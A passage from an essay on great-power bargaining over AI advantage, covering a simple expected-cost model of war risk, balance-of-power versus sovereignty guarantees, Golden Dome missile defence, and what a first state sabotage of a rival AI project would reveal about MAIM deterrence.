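The greatest obstacle to a deal is that the leading state would give up the most. Suppose it values its advantage at 20 and would lose 100 in a war. If it thinks pressing ahead carries a 10 per cent risk of war, it will refuse a deal that requires it to give up the advantage. If it thinks the risk is 25 per cent, it should accept. The weaker state's bargaining power thus comes from its ability to retaliate or disrupt the leader's plans, and that ability may decline as the gap grows. Aarne and Petrie conclude that lagging states may prefer to press for a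 balance-of-power guarantee early, while leading states would much rather offer a sovereignty guarantee, if they can make it credible.

Golden Dome will be an early test of whether the weaker side has time to respond. If the United States puts interceptors in orbit after 2030 and China has already deployed enough warheads and decoys to overwhelm them, the weaker side will have had time. Faster AI research would matter more if the time between designing a weapon and putting it into service also fell sharply. Hidden advances in software will be harder to judge, though a nuclear state that suddenly scattered its launchers without any public crisis might have learned that an enemy could track them. The best evidence about MAIM would be the first confirmed sabotage of a large AI project by a rival state, and whether the victim slowed down, rebuilt in a safer place or struck back.
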